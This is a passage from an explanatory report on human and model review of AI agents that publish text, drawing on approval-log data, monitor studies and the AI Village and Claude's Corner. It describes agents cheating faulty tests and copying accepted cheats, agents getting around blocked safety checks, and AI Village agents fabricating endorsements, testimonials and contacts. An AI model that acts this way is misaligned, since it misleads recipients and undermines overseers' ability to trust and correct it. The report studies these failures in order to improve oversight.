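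In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine older and newer research to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate a task lose the skill and attention they need to check it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to write smooth summaries. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on AI comes from users' self-reports and early studies. It is most useful for its list of remedies, several of which would suit a newsletter.

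### What approval logs show

Companies that sell agents also have records of real approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%.

An approval rate alone cannot show whether agents are good or people are inattentive. A reviewer who stops 3% of items may be catching every bad item from an agent with a 3% defect rate, or 15% of the bad items from an agent with a 20% defect rate. Telling these cases apart requires planting a known number of errors. The planted commands point to inattention, but the agents are probably good as well, since most prompts concern routine commands, and people stop reading because the agent is usually right.

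The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They evidently do use their judgement when they can understand what they are reviewing and have an opinion about it. But users may also reject a harmless plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

Many people who tire of prompts turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

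Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more optimistic. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. This is evidence that people steer their agents, but not that they notice harmful actions. Steering also requires someone to be present, and a publishing agent may post at night when no one is watching.

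A rule that makes an agent ask first depends on people judging its requests well. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules on what an agent could do alone, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. Under these rules, agents still took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and the participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt. An operator who is certain that some kind of post should never appear should forbid it rather than require approval.

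### Approving a plan

If people judge plans better than single actions, an operator might review what the agent intends to write. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight strategies to supervise agents operating live websites. Agents did problematic things less often under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve participants' ability to stop a problematic action as much once it was visible. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether the risky moment seemed to call for a decision.

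For a newsletter, the plan would be a list of the week's topics and sources. Reading it takes a minute, and an operator who sees "forum thread about missing charity money" can strike it out before the agent starts writing. Some programmers already work this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits and planned with the agent beforehand, and also watched it run and reviewed the result.

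Approving an agent's plan can't replace reading the text it writes. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But an agent approved to cover a charity concert, for example, can still name a man whom a forum user accuses of theft.

### Language models as first reviewers

The automated check blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic's testers saw, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The check has two stages. A language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. In earlier tests, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of an agent overstepping. With both stages, wrongful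 blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 cases.

False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because good items far outnumber bad ones. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models as monitors of coding agents. In the part closest to fact-checking, the model received a specification and a program, and had to say whether the program departed from the specification in a way the user should know about. The program's own tests did not reveal the departures. Given the raw files, GLM-5.3 flagged 72% of the altered programs and 24% of programs that needed no warning. When Sun and colleagues grouped related pieces of code and set them beside the matching passages of the specification, it flagged 76% and 12%. On records of real conversations between users and agents, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of those that called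 for a warning and 88% of those that didn't, so its warnings barely separated the two groups.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, 10 of which are bad. The tests differed in difficulty, so the table does not rank the models.

| Reviewing model | Missed | False alarms | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's check, quick stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 9 | 84 |
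| Anthropic's check, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 with sorted evidence | 24% | 12% | 8 | 119 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna on raw conversations | 10% | 88% | 9 | 871 |

The four reviewers catch about the same number of bad items, but the number they leave for a person to read ranges from 12 to 880. An operator trying out a reviewing model should therefore run it on a few hundred ordinary posts and count how many it flags before testing it on bad ones.

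More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models that had the sorted evidence. The model had the relevant evidence in view in roughly 70 to 80% of failures in the two parts of the test that used programs, and in every failure in the conversations. Anthropic similarly found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A model checking a news item could likewise have both "police questioned the owner" and "police charged the owner" in view and miss the difference.

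Without sorting, three models were also worse at finding the relevant evidence in longer conversations. Their average success rate fell from 67% on the shortest third of the conversations to 42% on the longest third. A reviewing model will probably do better if the software gives it one claim at a time with the supporting passage than if it receives a whole newsletter and twenty web pages.

### Leniency, shared errors and a second reviewer

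A model that reviews its own draft may be too lenient, as noted earlier. Sun and colleagues' results allow a small check of this. They had GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max grade the work of eight other models, including GLM-5.3, a close relative of GLM-5.2. On one of six measures, with raw files, GLM-5.2 scored its relative 0.27 higher than Qwen did on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap averaged 0.14 for the other seven models. GLM-5.2 did not favour its relative on the other five measures. This is weak evidence that models are lenient towards others in their family, and it concerns short technical answers. A model could well be more lenient towards its own prose, since it may prefer the way it writes.

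A writer's explanations can also sway a reviewer. Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the coding agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's searches, the check performed worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. Likewise, a reviewer, whether a model or a person, shouldn't see a publishing agent's note that it has "verified all claims against primary sources".

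In Anthropic's study, the model's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it let through. The testers therefore raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their catches had been independent of the model's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A careful reader would add more, but even a different kind of reviewer can miss the same things as the first.

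The rule for combining two models' verdicts also matters. Suppose two models each catch 76% of bad items and wrongly flag 12% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough to stop an item, together they catch 94% of bad items but flag 23% of good ones. If both must object, they catch 58% and flag 1.4%. Real models' errors overlap, so both the gains and the losses will be smaller. Either model's objection should be enough to hold a post that accuses someone, but the operator could require both to object before holding a concert listing.

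The second model should come from another developer and look up the sources itself. If it relies on passages the writer selected, it can't tell whether the writer took them out of context. Looking up sources exposes the reviewer to web pages containing text designed to manipulate AI models. Anthropic avoids this risk by keeping such material away from its check, but a fact-checker has to accept it, so the program around the fact-checker should only let it approve or hold a post.

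### Whether a rejection changes what the agent does next

The closest experiments are discouraging about whether AI agents do better work after a rejection, as an editor expects of a reporter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and agents could report the fault instead. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

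In one experiment, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an AI reviewer. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats (34%) went on to cheat. It is unclear how much of this was imitation, because in other experiments between 6% and 44% of agents cheated with nothing to copy, depending largely on whether their instructions stated that code passing the tests would be accepted. In a cleaner comparison, agents saw the same cheat with different labels. When it was labeled "accepted", 96% copied it, and when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still did.

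Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. One is that an accepted cheat signals permission, and a rejection removes that signal. The other is that the record still contains a working method, even when the cheat is labeled as rejected. This also applies to a single agent with a memory. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it.

Other experiments in the series suggest what an operator could do besides rejecting work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases. Warnings worked best. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this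 to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record of past work made almost no difference. Models also varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat.

A vetoed draft that stays in the agent's memory is still available as a bad example, even if it is marked "rejected". An operator who vetoes a post should therefore move the draft somewhere the agent cannot read it, start a new session, and add a sentence to the instructions that names the fault and the rule it broke.

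The operator should also look for what led the agent to write the bad post. In Vaid's experiments, it was a test that models could pass only by cheating. When Vaid added a note saying that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in one model, but only from 95% to 81% in another. A 1,500-word minimum for a newsletter creates a similar problem in a week with little news, because the agent may be able to reach that length only by padding or making things up. Allowing it to publish a short issue would probably help more than any number of vetoes.

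Some agents try to get around obstacles. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that retried a software release with an option that skipped a safety check after the release had failed that check. In another case, an agent tried to post a report on a public website after its upload to an internal drive failed. Claude Code now stops and calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A publishing agent could have a similar rule with lower limits, because it acts less often. Only the program that enforces the review should have the posting password.

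### How far the results carry over to prose

People reviewing posts should catch faults such as insults or the naming of a private person far more often than Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Anyone can see such faults by reading the post, whereas reading a command such as "python3 setup.py" isn't enough to tell what it will do. People reviewing posts also sit down to read, while a permission prompt interrupts other work.

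A false statement, by contrast, resembles a silent defect, because a sentence with the wrong closing date reads just like one with the right date. Rereading the draft for sense doesn't expose the error, just as rerunning the supplied example doesn't expose a silent defect. Opening the source would expose it, but a reviewer who finds the text convincing has little reason to do that. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Errors may be harder to notice in prose than in code, because code sometimes fails visibly.

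Knowing the subject probably helps people review an agent's posts, as it appeared to help programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So a local-events newsletter may be safer with a reviewer who knows the town than with one who knows a lot about AI.

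Publishing agents may also reuse what they find in their records, as the agents in Vaid's experiment did. But Vaid's percentages should not be applied to them at all, since few publishing agents face a test that only cheating can pass. None of these experiments covers matters of taste, such as whether a joke is unkind or whether ten replies to the same person are too many.

Until someone measures catch rates for published prose, an operator would be wise to assume that reviewers catch about 40% of factual errors, and to work out what happens if the true figure is lower. At a 14% catch rate, a reviewer who reads every post on the social account would take almost five months on average to catch the first error, compared with the 29 days calculated earlier for a 70% rate.

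### Queue length, batches and what the reviewer sees

Sending more items to a human reviewer can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that an agent's safeguards must limit how much they escalate, partly because an attacker could otherwise flood the reviewer. On a community forum, a troublemaker could provoke the agent into drafting dozens of borderline replies, hoping that the reviewer approves the worst one.

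No experiment has established a safe queue length for prose. The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts is a reason not to read a week's 210 community replies in one sitting. Reading thirty a day would be better, and reading a dozen picked by a filter, plus a small random sample, would be better still. The riskiest should come first, while the reviewer is fresh. If the queue is still too long to read properly, the operator can raise the threshold for flagging or have the agent publish less, rather than have the reviewer read faster, which would only hide the overload.

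Reviewing replies in short batches can reveal problems that are missed when each is reviewed alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that actions can be acceptable individually but unacceptable in combination. One reply might mention a member's employer, another the street where she lives and a third her daughter's school. A reviewer who saw them separately could approve all three. The software should group replies by the person they concern. It should also require a decision on each marked item, because a button that approves the whole batch would bring back the habit of clicking through.

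Most approval screens show too little of what matters. In commercial products, most prompts are just a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Showing everything the agent did is no better, since several of the professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends direct evidence, such as screenshots, and an interface organised around what the user asked for. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display reduced the time people spent finding errors, though this doesn't necessarily mean they found more of them.

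For a publishing agent, the review screen should show the post as readers will see it and say who will receive it. It should put the supporting passage next to each factual claim, so the reviewer can check the source at a glance. It should highlight people's names and mark anyone the agent has not mentioned before. It should also list what has changed since the last item, including any new topic or source and any edit to the persona or memory file. If a model has already reviewed the post, the screen should show its verdict only after the person has recorded their own, because automation bias will otherwise keep the person's review from being independent.

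An operator can also measure how well its reviewer catches errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. A program could change a date or a name in one post a week. The estimate would stay rough for a long time. After 20 weeks, a reviewer who had caught 14 of the 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Knowing about the planted errors will probably also make the reviewer more alert. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command never ran it. A newsletter needs the same protection, so the software must restore the correct text before publication even if the reviewer approves the planted error.

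## Agents observed for months: Claude's Corner, the AI Village and Moltbook

The experiments on reviewers mostly lasted hours, but a few operators have let the public watch their agents for months. Anthropic checks every essay that its retired model Claude Opus 3 publishes in Claude's Corner. The charity Sage at first let the agents in its AI Village email strangers freely, then restricted them after people complained. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, each owner decides how closely to supervise their agent.

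### Claude's Corner

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after interviewing it about its preferences. The model expressed an interest in sharing its writing outside conversations with users, and the company suggested a blog. The newsletter began in February on terms set out in Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It was to appear weekly for at least three months. Staff review each essay before publication and post it by hand without editing it, and they promised "a high bar for vetoing any content".

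Reading one essay a week takes perhaps ten minutes, so staff can easily review everything. Because they post each essay by hand, nothing can go out while they are away. The subject matter is mostly mild. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) reports that in the first essay the model introduced itself, reflected on retirement and wondered whether it had real experiences. Such an essay is unlikely to hurt anyone. But Anthropic also planned to try giving the model access to news, and an essay about the news could easily name somebody.

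The high bar for vetoes follows from the newsletter's purpose. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status and wants to act on their preferences when that is easy to do. Vetoing an essay therefore overrides the model's preference as well as depriving readers of that week's essay. This raises V, the value lost in the veto formula when a reviewer stops a good item, so the reviewer needs stronger grounds for a veto. The promise not to edit raises the bar further, because staff cannot cut one doubtful paragraph and publish the rest. A newsletter that exists to inform its readers has little reason to adopt the high bar or the promise not to edit.

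Anthropic relies partly on labelling instead. A notice on one of the later essays says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company and that the company does not necessarily endorse its views. This protects Anthropic's reputation, but it would not help a person wrongly accused in an essay.

The public record leaves out most of what another operator would want to know. Reletter, a commercial index of newsletters, at one point listed three issues in its entry for *Claude Opus 3*, two from two months earlier and one from the previous fortnight. A weekly schedule would have produced eight or nine by then. Either the newsletter had fallen well behind or the index had missed issues, so the count doesn't show how many essays appeared, how regularly they appeared, or whether the series lasted its three months.

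Anthropic also did not publish a criterion for vetoes, as The Verge's *Anthropic gives its retired Claude AI a Substack* noted at the launch. Nor did Anthropic promise in its announcement to disclose vetoes. Even a complete archive would therefore be hard to interpret, because a missing week might mean that staff had stopped an essay, that they were on holiday, or that nobody had asked the model for one. Other operators would learn more from a line such as "we held back one draft this month because it named a private person" than from the essays.

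### The AI Village's first months

The AI Village has run on weekdays since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email account, and the staff set the group a new goal every one to four weeks. The Village began with four agents and had more than 15 by June 2026.

At first, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, recalls that viewers helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. He dates this period to April–August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that staff closed the chat partway through a merchandise-selling contest. AI Digest, the website that hosts the Village, lists that contest as starting on 26 June and ending by mid-July. Either way, by autumn the agents were working without viewers in the chat.

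The staff then stepped in mainly to set goals or to help when agents gave up or had serious technical trouble. One exception came in September, when the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 human participants. Staff intervened to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics board approval. Tekofsky also reports that the staff eventually removed o3, an OpenAI model, after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months. It had once convinced the other agents that an invented list of 93 contacts was real, and they lost more than eight hours as a result.

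Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes AI Digest's summaries of each AI Village goal. AI Digest warns that these may contain inaccuracies, and some do. One summary reports that emails to more than 50 charities in the autumn brought "zero responses", although one charity had replied twice.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

In October 2025, the staff told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and the Village's Claude models began promoting it to charities. When their next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

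In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counts about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send within two weeks. Most contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits website in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite refusal showed it had "read and reviewed" the website. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the website, and that this was social proof. In later emails, agents wrote that Heifer had found the website valuable, and then that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1, which had correctly understood the rejection it received, eventually told charities that Heifer was "deploying globally".

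Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of an endorsement, but the agent wrote the false version. The reviewing models in Sun and colleagues' tests similarly overlooked problems in material they had been given. A shared chat made the problem worse because one agent's misreading became another's source, so four agents repeating the same endorsement provided no more evidence for it than one.

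But the false claims in the puzzle-game emails did not come from a shared misunderstanding. Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed a game reviewer's channel "for years". The other Claude models' emails were accurate at first but became false after about five to ten messages. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, but it might also have started making false claims if it had sent dozens.

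An operator who reads only the first few items can miss this pattern, since the first five puzzle-game emails from most of the agents would have looked fine. A small random sample would have worked much better. If half of the 300 emails contained a false claim, five chosen at random had a 97% chance of including at least one. Even a reviewer who recognised only 40% of the false emails would have had a 67% chance of catching one. Reading five emails takes a few minutes, though checking their claims takes longer.

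Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. They found no such intention behind the Heifer claims, so a reviewer searching for dishonest intentions would have missed them. To catch them, the reviewer would have had to compare the emails with what Heifer wrote.

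### A blogging goal in November

On 17 November, Binksmith gave the agents a new goal. Each was to start a blog, write on whatever it liked, respond to other bloggers and build an audience. They had a week, which might be extended to two. His message, quoted in AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), set no limits on whom they could approach.

The blogs seem to have gone fairly well. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week, the most of any agent, and had 106 by early February. Subscribers had chosen to hear from an AI, and many readers were probably already following the Village, since its viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers.

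According to the machine-written summary, Haiku 4.5 also led a campaign that week to post the agents' story in the comment sections of data-analysis blogs, with 50 placements and a "100% success rate". That rate is hard to believe, because the same summary lists paywalls, compulsory logins and disabled comments. Its dates are unreliable too, since a debugging effort reported as taking nine days appears to start around day 237 of the Village, and the goal ended on day 241. If the campaign took place, a goal about publishing turned into outreach within days. An operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it to find readers should expect this kind of outreach.

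Tekofsky's account of the false emails appeared on 21 November, four days into the blogging goal. The staff therefore knew about the unsolicited emails at least five weeks before banning them.

### The Christmas emails

On 22 December, Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Within hours, the agents were emailing software developers to thank them for their work. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes Binksmith's message, followed by a machine-written history of the week.

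The instruction about appreciation had little effect. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed one message from the Village's public transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 wanted to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions, which reveals the author's email. It declared the act complete after checking that it had clicked "send", that a confirmation had appeared, and that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. None of these checks could show whether Pike was pleased.

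He wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. The agent's list that morning also included Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the programming language C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. According to the machine-written history, van Rossum replied "Stop" and the developer Dan Abramov asked an agent to tell the others that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". The history also includes a warm reply from a chair-caning business.

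The history dates the complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day. Opus 4.5's log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 10:28 Pacific time that day. That is 18:28 in Coordinated Universal Time, which the history seems to use, so the email was sent 18 minutes after the time recorded for the complaints. An agent's remark that the complaints vindicated "Adam's new policy" also suggests that the agent read them on 26 December, when the policy began. Such errors would not matter in a casual digest, but readers of an incident record need the correct order of events to judge how quickly the operator reacted.

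The number of emails is also uncertain. The history mentions hundreds, which is plausible for ten agents over the week, since its daily counts add up to 92 from three agents in the first two days. But some of its totals are for "acts", which included thanking fellow agents, and Tekofsky's staff-written review of the year gives no total for the thank-you emails.

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and added the rule to their standing instructions. According to the machine-written history, the agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and 37 minutes later he ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub too. By February, Tekofsky was describing the rule more broadly, as one against unsolicited messages to humans.

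### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought Tekofsky's November article missed the point by focusing on false claims. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without human review. In his view, taking time out of a stranger's day "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

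Binksmith explained in a reply, which Willison added to the article, that the project studies how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that the agents need email accounts to do this. He expected the time wasted to be minimal. The agents had not emailed many people until recently, he wrote, so the staff had not seriously considered the question. He said that Pike's reaction and the wider response had been more negative than the staff had predicted, and that in retrospect they should have changed the instructions during the poverty goal.

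Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 200 people each spent a minute on a thank-you email, that would total little more than three hours. Each message was also low-stakes by the usual tests, since it affected one person and caused no lasting damage. His explanation for the delay is weaker. The agents attempted hundreds of emails in the autumn, but most went to invented addresses and only a few dozen arrived.

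Willison's argument does not depend on the number of minutes. People email strangers without permission, and most recipients tolerate it, partly because writing a sincere note takes effort. That effort limits how many such notes anyone receives and makes them mean more. An agent can write to every well-known programmer with almost no human effort. Requiring a person to approve each message restores a little of that effort and ensures that somebody has at least decided this recipient should get this message. Quickly approving fifty messages in a row would restore hardly any of it.

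Recipients had two other reasons to complain. The email to Pike carried a notice that conversations with the agent are published online by default, so anyone who replied to object could have their objection published. The sender's name was given only as "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments blaming Anthropic, which had no part in the project. An agent's messages should name its operator so that recipients know where to complain.

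Willison first thought an instruction was a poor remedy and the staff should have cut off the agents' email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail, so some instruction was unavoidable. This is true of the Village, whose agents have unrestricted use of a computer. An ordinary publishing agent rarely needs that much freedom, and its operator can avoid giving it any way to send email.

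### The approval tool

By June 2026, the Village had replaced the outright ban with a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans, an agent must name the recipient and submit the text, which staff then approve or deny. To be approved, a message should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith explains that the agents had often overestimated how valuable their outreach would be, or had not considered the recipient at all.

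The Christmas email clearly fails this criterion, because a stranger's thank-you note gives a famous programmer little of value. A well-tested report of a security flaw might be quite valuable. The criterion also rules out emails that do no harm but bring no benefit. That would be far too strict for most published items, because readers can simply ignore a dull blog post, but it is reasonable for emails, which interrupt the people who receive them.

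The criterion is less suited to catching false claims. An email that offered a charity a free benefits website and said Heifer had "validated" it would seem valuable to a reviewer who saw only the recipient and the text. The reviewer would have to ask for Heifer's letter to find out that the claim was false. An approval form that required a source for every claim about a third party would have exposed this, because the agent would have had to attach the letter, in which Heifer refused.

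Replies to people who wrote first are exempt, and so is contact with AI systems outside the Village. Exempting replies makes sense for preventing annoyance, since the other person started the conversation. But it leaves recipients unprotected against false statements, which may do more harm in a reply because someone who asked is more likely to rely on the answer.

A less obvious gap in the exemption for outside AIs is that messages sent to them can reach humans. In March 2026, the staff gave the agents the goal of interacting with other agents on the internet. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), another machine-written history, reports that they opened more than 20 requests for contact on the GitHub pages of other agent projects, where people usually maintain the pages and receive the notifications. The history also describes an outside agent and its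 human companion helping to submit the Village's comment to a United States standards agency after the Village agents' own attempts had failed. If this is accurate, an outside AI can pass a message on to humans. A safer exemption would depend on who ends up reading the message, regardless of who receives it first.

Agents could also ignore the tool. They still have their own email accounts, and after a denial the software only prompts them not to send the message. This may work well with models that follow instructions reliably, but an operator who copies the idea should have the approval program send the messages itself, which even a simple script can do.

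Substack is a website for humans, but Binksmith does not explain whether the rule requires approval for each new post on an agent's own blog. The rule clearly covers updates on other people's sites. In spring 2026, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that the agents had raised $115 from three supporters for Doctors Without Borders.

Apart from these approvals, the staff rarely intervene. The agents run for 20 hours a week, and in a typical week the staff send an opening message and one to four steering messages. With 15 agents, that is one steering message for every 75 to 300 hours of agent work. Binksmith acknowledges that the staff miss "a great deal". They focus on first contact with strangers, which drew the worst complaints, and nearly everything else goes unread unless a viewer or researcher finds it.

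Agents can accomplish less when people intervene less. The AI Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, when viewers were in the chat, and less in 2026, despite using more capable models. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop partly to the absence of humans prodding and helping the agents, and partly to the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. The lower total is acceptable for a research project that wants to see what agents do alone, but most operators just want a good newsletter.

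### Who is steering an agent on Moltbook?

Because the chat was closed, the Village's staff were fairly confident that the agents' strategies were their own. Moltbook's readers can't be as confident that a post is the agent's own, because the owner may have dictated it or told the agent what to argue. A hostile post therefore may not show what agents do unsupervised.

Posting times offer a clue to whether an agent's owner prompted its posts. An OpenClaw agent that nobody is prompting wakes at regular intervals, whereas owners send instructions at irregular ones. One measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posted at every half-hourly heartbeat would score close to 0. An account that posted at random moments would score about 1, and one that posted in bursts separated by long silences would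 score higher.

A low coefficient of variation in the gaps between posts is stronger evidence of a schedule than a high one is of a human. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time. The gaps average five hours, and their coefficient of variation is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, which is almost the same as for an account that posts at random, even though no human has intervened. The gaps would still be close to multiples of 30 minutes, so an analyst should also look for that pattern, although long sessions and restarts would blur it.

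A regular posting rhythm does not rule out human influence either. Timing can suggest who started a session, but not who set the agent's tone. Wilson and colleagues' experiment on Moltbook showed that the persona file strongly affects tone, so an owner who writes a quarrelsome one and then leaves the agent alone has still shaped every post that follows.

Operators can have their own agent's software record, with each post, whether a schedule or a person triggered it and which version of the persona file was in use. If a post later causes trouble, these records help the operator decide whether to change the schedule, the file or the owner's behaviour.

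### How the approaches compare

The table compares Claude's Corner with the Village before and after its restrictions on outreach. Moltbook does not fit in the table because each agent's owner makes the four choices separately.

| Choice | Claude's Corner | AI Village, autumn 2025 | AI Village, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review cadence | Every essay, before publication | No routine approval of emails | First contact with people, before sending; replies and contact with AIs exempt |
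| Veto threshold | "High bar", no published criterion | None before sending | Message must have substantial value to the recipient |
| Escalation rule | None stated | Staff intervene at their discretion | Agents must refer first contacts to staff; otherwise discretion |
| Incident record | None promised | Public transcripts and articles by staff | The same, plus data released to researchers |

Anthropic and the Village have nearly opposite veto thresholds. Anthropic publishes an essay unless there is a strong reason to stop it, while the Village holds back outreach unless there is a good reason to send it. Both are sensible, because people choose to subscribe to a newsletter but don't ask for cold emails. An operator whose agent does both needs both thresholds, since Anthropic's would let through most of the thank-you notes if applied to emails, and the Village's would block many harmless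 essays.

The Village has a much better record of what went wrong. Because its transcripts were public, Willison could publish a minute-by-minute account of the email to Pike the next day without help from the staff. He had to extract the data from the web page with a software tool because the incident was hard to find in the normal display. To turn a transcript into an incident record, somebody still has to write down the cause and the remedy.

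Published accounts can also change. In Willison's quotation from the November article, the agents "sent" about 300 emails, but the article now describes them as "attempting" to send that many. The new wording is more accurate because most of the addresses did not exist. The article includes an update about the later ban on unsolicited emails but does not note the change of verb. An operator who keeps incident records should date such changes so that readers can tell what was known when.

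On Moltbook, Wilson and colleagues used a different kind of control, locking the persona file. This takes no reviewer time and applies at all hours, but it cannot prevent a false or unkind post.

None of these observations can establish how well a form of oversight works. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* likens it to a field site. The Village has usually had one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a fault may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy. Agents also influence one another. If complaints became rarer after the approval tool was introduced, the cause might be the tool, newer models, different goals or the instructions that preceded the tool.

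Rates are also missing. The 300 emails became known because staff looked into them, and the Christmas emails became known because a famous recipient responded angrily in public. Less prominent people may have deleted similar messages without complaining. Binksmith does not give the number of approval requests or the share that staff deny. A denial rate would be as ambiguous as the approval rates for coding agents unless outsiders could also read a sample of the requests.

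The Village could test its substantial-value rule without sending any messages. Staff could randomly assign agents to work with or without the rule and have them draft outreach for a week. Readers who did not know which agents had the rule could then judge whether they would have welcomed each message and check its claims against the sources.

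## Automated newsletters and news stories in commercial use

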